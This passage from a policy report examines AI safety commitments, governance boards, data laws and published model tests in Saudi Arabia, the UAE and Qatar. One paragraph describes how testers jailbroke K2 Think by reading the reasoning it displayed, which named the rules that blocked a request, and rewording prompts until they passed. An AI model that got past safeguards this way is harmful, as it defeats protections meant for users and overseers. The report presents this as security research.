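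The shortcut saves money at little risk for a company whose models trail the leaders, but it works less well for specialised systems. A model trained on genetic sequences might do badly on a general biology quiz and still be useful for designing a pathogen. G42 acknowledges that the risks of biological design tools are less studied and says it must develop its own measures for them. Such tools could be closer to G42's business than to that of most language-model companies, because M42, the health company it formed with Mubadala, runs the Emirati Genome Program.

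If a model needs stronger safeguards against misuse than G42 can provide, G42 must restrict the model's deployment. If G42 cannot protect the weights well enough, it must pause further development. Four executives on a Frontier AI Governance Board would enforce these rules: the chief responsible AI officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel. They review models and refer serious breaches to G42's executive leadership committee. A separate review committee can halt projects "in extreme cases". The council above the board and the review committee gets its authority from the chief executive.

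In October 2025, 17 months after the Seoul summit, G42 wrote that this top council was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had not yet begun. The executive board already existed by then. In a press release, G42 also promised annual external reviews, which could be a stronger check than any internal one if the reviewers publish their findings.

Company insiders make the final decisions elsewhere too. At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release a model. G42's internal arrangements are therefore normal for the industry, but the company faces less outside pressure to keep its commitments. A Californian developer that ignored its own framework would be breaking state law and might face a lawsuit, a newspaper investigation or a former employee's testimony to a legislative committee. G42 faces none of these at home. Brundage (2026)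 warns that outsiders everywhere lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and fewer outsiders are in a position to try in Abu Dhabi.

### Published tests of Falcon, K2 and ALLaM

TII has released its Falcon models for anyone to download, but as of December 2025 it had not published the safety framework it promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists five other signers that had not published theirs, including Mistral and the American company Inflection AI, so Western companies missed the deadline too. Humain, founded a year after the Seoul summit, is not listed as a signer or among the twelve companies with a published policy.

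The missing framework matters more for open models. A developer that keeps its weights private can add filters later or withdraw the model. Once TII has published a Falcon model, anyone can remove its safeguards, so TII needs to find any dangerous abilities before release. When the company Hugging Face put a demo of Falcon 180B online in 2023, it warned that the model had not had advanced alignment training and could produce problematic outputs.

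The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Falcon 180B, the largest Falcon model released up to 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24, a little over a third of that threshold. The estimate uses a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of parameters (180 billion) by the number of words or word-pieces in the training data (about 3.5 trillion), and then by six.

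MBZUAI and G42 published some safety results for K2 Think, their 2025 reasoning model, which is unrelated to the Chinese model Kimi K2. Its safety scores averaged about 0.75 out of 1 and were lowest for cybersecurity and data protection. Soon after the release, the security company Adversa AI reported that it had got around the model's safeguards. The model displayed its reasoning, including which rules had blocked a request, and the testers used this to rewrite the request until it worked.

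In 2025, Omer Nacar evaluated the public chat service for ALLaM, the Saudi-developed Arabic model that Humain took over. He ran 23 prompts five times each and had three leading American models grade the 115 answers. The answers to safety prompts scored about 4.5 out of 5. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since only some of the prompts concerned safety and the graders were language models.

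These tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, while the frontier commitments concern whether it has dangerous abilities once someone gets past the refusals. K2 Think was built on a fairly small Chinese model that anyone could already download, so it probably added little danger, and the lack of a biological weapons test is not a serious lapse. This gap in testing will matter if Humain or G42 trains a model near the frontier, and both now have, or expect to get, the chips to try.

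### Which laws bind anyone?

By the end of 2025, none of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar had passed a general AI law. They had voluntary ethics principles, charters and guidelines, along with data protection laws that are binding but give the state broad discretion.

| State | Main binding law | What it leaves to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Personal Data Protection Law, fully enforceable since September 2024 | Public bodies may process data without consent for security and public-interest reasons |
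| UAE | Federal data protection law of 2021 | Does not apply to government data or to government bodies that control it |
| Qatar | Personal data privacy law of 2016 | Officials may exempt processing for national security and several other purposes |

Some narrower rules have more force. Since 2023 the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws and courts, has regulated companies that process personal data with autonomous systems. In 2024 Qatar's central bank issued AI rules for the financial firms it licenses, so a bank in Doha has clearer duties when it uses AI than a ministry does.

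In practice, rights-based limits constrain the Gulf states least. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that American officials believed ToTok, a messaging app with links to G42, was an Emirati spying tool, which its makers denied. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores, but no Emirati court or regulator publicly examined the matter. G42's principles now include privacy and consent, and its staff may apply them sincerely, but the Emirati data law would not stop a security agency from asking G42 to violate them.

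Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would let some data centres in the kingdom operate under the law of the customer's country. A German company, for example, could keep European protections for data it stored near Riyadh. One version, which resembles an embassy, would be reserved for a foreign government's own data. Saudi citizens could not choose foreign law in this way, so the kingdom would be able to sell computing power to customers who care about rights-based limits without adopting those limits itself.

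### Why sign what you may not believe in?

Political scientists and lawyers have asked the same question about human rights treaties, which autocracies sign in large numbers. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, published in 2002, compared the records of 166 countries over about four decades in areas such as torture and fair trials. Countries that ratified a treaty often behaved no better than those that did not, and sometimes worse. She suggested that signing itself earns a country immediate approval, while weak monitoring means it faces few consequences for breaking its promise, and that the approval may even reduce the pressure to change. Critics answered that ratification also brings more scrutiny, which makes abuses more visible and can make a country look worse on paper than before.

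Beth Simmons was more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), arguing that treaties work through people inside the country. Treaties put an issue on the government's agenda, give citizens something to cite in court, and encourage groups to organise. She found the largest effects in countries that were partly democratic or in transition, where people had a reason to organise and some chance of success. She found little effect in stable autocracies. She also described "strategic ratifiers", governments that join mainly because their neighbours have and staying out would attract criticism.

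Emilie Hafner-Burton's 2005 article *Trading Human Rights* used data on 177 states between 1972 and 2002. It found that trade agreements with hard human rights standards, which tie market access to behaviour, often reduced repression. Human rights treaties and trade agreements with soft standards did not do so systematically. Hard standards work by coercion, since a government that wants the trade accepts reforms it would never have chosen otherwise.

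Hafner-Burton's finding fits the Gulf best. G42 gave up Huawei equipment and Chinese shares, which was expensive, when Washington made access to American chips depend on it. Nobody offered a comparable reward for frontier safety tests, and TII still had no framework 19 months after promising one. Washington did not make chips depend on surveillance rules either, and the Gulf states have not adopted any like Europe's. These cases cover only three kinds of norm and a handful of companies, so they illustrate her theory more than they test it.

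Hathaway's account explains the UAE's repeated signatures, since none of the first four statements came with monitoring or penalties. It explains Qatar less well, because if signing requires almost nothing and brings approval, Qatar should have signed everything. Perhaps nobody invited it, as Bletchley had a short guest list. Or perhaps it needed approval less before Qai existed, because it was not asking for large numbers of chips.

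Of Simmons's three routes, only the government's own agenda is available in the Gulf, because courts and independent groups cannot compel a ruler to act. That route can still matter, because staff hired to satisfy foreigners can catch real problems. G42 now employs people to assess models, and it had drawn up 23 initiatives for responsible AI by late 2025.

A more generous reading is that Emirati leaders hold some of these norms for their own reasons. A small, rich state under missile attack has good reason to fear automated hacking and biological weapons, the two dangers G42 chose to test for. If its leaders do fear them, the UAE might keep testing for them without outside pressure. The evidence does not distinguish this motive from a wish to look like a responsible partner.

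### Does less oil money mean less safety work?

No Gulf government publishes what it spends on AI safety, so any answer here is an inference. Safety work is cheap next to hardware. If Humain employed 50 safety staff at $400,000 each, they would cost $20 million a year, about 0.2% of the $8.5 billion a year that Epoch AI's figures imply for owning and running a gigawatt of data center capacity. Cutting them would save almost nothing, but companies short of cash still cut small teams, especially ones that slow releases and bring in no revenue.

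Falling income could make the Gulf programs depend more on partners who care about safety, but this would probably strengthen technology protection and do little for frontier safety in the Gulf's own models. Lenders ask who will rent the data centre and on what terms, but nothing suggests they ask whether the models could help someone make biological weapons. American tenants want physical security and protection for their models' weights, and Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 came with binding security assurances.

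American models running in the Gulf are a partial exception. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes requires the company to show that its safeguards hold even in a third party's environment. If OpenAI and others take the same view, American companies will do the most careful safety work in the Gulf, on their own models, and that work will end when they leave.

Less money could also weaken the Gulf states' adherence to Western safety norms. Chinese models are free to download, and Aramco already runs models from DeepSeek, one of the three developers that failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index. That grade covers the company as a whole, so it doesn't show that every use of its models is dangerous, and Aramco can add its own controls. But a Saudi ministry that could no longer afford American services would probably choose on price and quality, and no Saudi law would require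 it to ask how the developer had tested the model for weapons risks.

If Gulf funds had less money, they would also have less influence over American developers, but there is no public sign that they have used their shares to ask any developer for weaker or stronger safety practices. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the index while several Gulf funds held its shares.

### Who can object to a sponsor?

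If one of G42's committees wanted to stop a system that a security agency had ordered, it would appeal to the chief executive, who answers to Sheikh Tahnoon. Tahnoon is also the national security adviser, so he might himself be the customer. In Saudi Arabia, Mohammed bin Salman chairs both Humain and SDAIA, which supervises the data protection law and wrote the national AI ethics principles. An SDAIA official who thought Humain had broken the rules would have to report it to Humain's own chairman.

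Foreign board members are in the best position to object. Microsoft's president sits on the board of G42, and G42's top responsible-AI council reports to that board and, where required, to shareholders. Microsoft could object, and could leave if it were ignored. It would probably do so if chips or models leaked to China, because that would endanger its own standing in Washington. It is much less certain that Microsoft would do so over surveillance of Emirati residents, and there is no publicly known case of it doing so.

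Employees are in a weak position to speak out. Most skilled staff are foreigners, and many need their employer's sponsorship to live in the country, so they can lose their home as well as their job if they complain publicly. The whistleblower channels in the Paris Call would address this problem. That may be one reason neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has joined, though this is a guess, and the meeting's guest list may explain their absence better.

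Concentrated power could help safety too. American AI bills have to survive company lobbying, committees and often a governor's veto. Sheikh Tahnoon could order independent testing of every Falcon and G42 model, and no company in Abu Dhabi would fight him in court. G42's quick break with Huawei shows how fast such an order can take effect. But the testing would last only as long as he or his successor wanted it to. A future chairman could drop a voluntary framework without announcing it, since there is no law to repeal.

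A change of sponsor would probably do more damage to frontier safety work than to chip security. Any new ruler who wanted American chips would have to keep the guards, the logs and the ban on Chinese tenants, but the four-person safety board would have to persuade him to keep it.

### What happened when Washington relaxed

In 2025 the Trump administration dropped much of the US government's AI safety policy. That makes the year the closest thing to a test of whether the Gulf states adopted safety norms only to please Washington. If they had, they should have begun to drop them too.

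| Date | In Washington | In the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, which had made developers of the largest models report safety tests; the US refused the Paris statement | The UAE signed the Paris statement; G42 presented its safety framework there |
| May–June 2025 | The Commerce Department withdrew the diffusion rule and took "safety" out of the name of its AI safety institute | Humain launched, without a published frontier safety policy |
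| October–November 2025 | The department licensed chips for G42 and Humain, with security and reporting terms | G42 published its first responsible-AI report |
| July 2026 | The UAE moved to lighter export controls | No known change in safety policy |
| November 2026 | The US did not sign the Paris Call | Only Bahrain signed |

G42 published more about safety in the year Washington lost interest in the subject than in any previous year. This is the best evidence that its safety work does not depend entirely on American pressure. However, nobody outside G42 has reported whether it tested models more or less carefully that year.

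G42 may also have released its report to look trustworthy while it waited for a US export licence. The report came out in October 2025, the month before the Commerce Department approved chip exports to the company. The officials G42 had to persuade still cared a great deal about security, even if they no longer talked about AI safety. G42 also wanted to impress Microsoft and European customers, and a company that sells in the EU has to follow the AI Act regardless of US policy.

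The United States never relaxed the condition that mattered most to it. Gulf companies still needed chip licences throughout 2025, so it is impossible to tell from that year whether G42 would have returned to Chinese suppliers if it had been free to. The July 2026 rule comes closer to such a test for Emirati government agencies. They no longer need licences, so American officials have one less occasion to ask what the chips are for. Any effect on the agencies' conduct would be hard to see from outside, because they are exempt from the UAE's data law.

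The UAE signed in Paris in 2025 even though the United States did not. It stayed out of the Paris Call in 2026, four months after Washington had rewarded it for its help in the war. It may have been following the United States, or it may have disliked the clauses on independent testing. Bahrain, which relies on American protection at least as much, signed the 2026 call.
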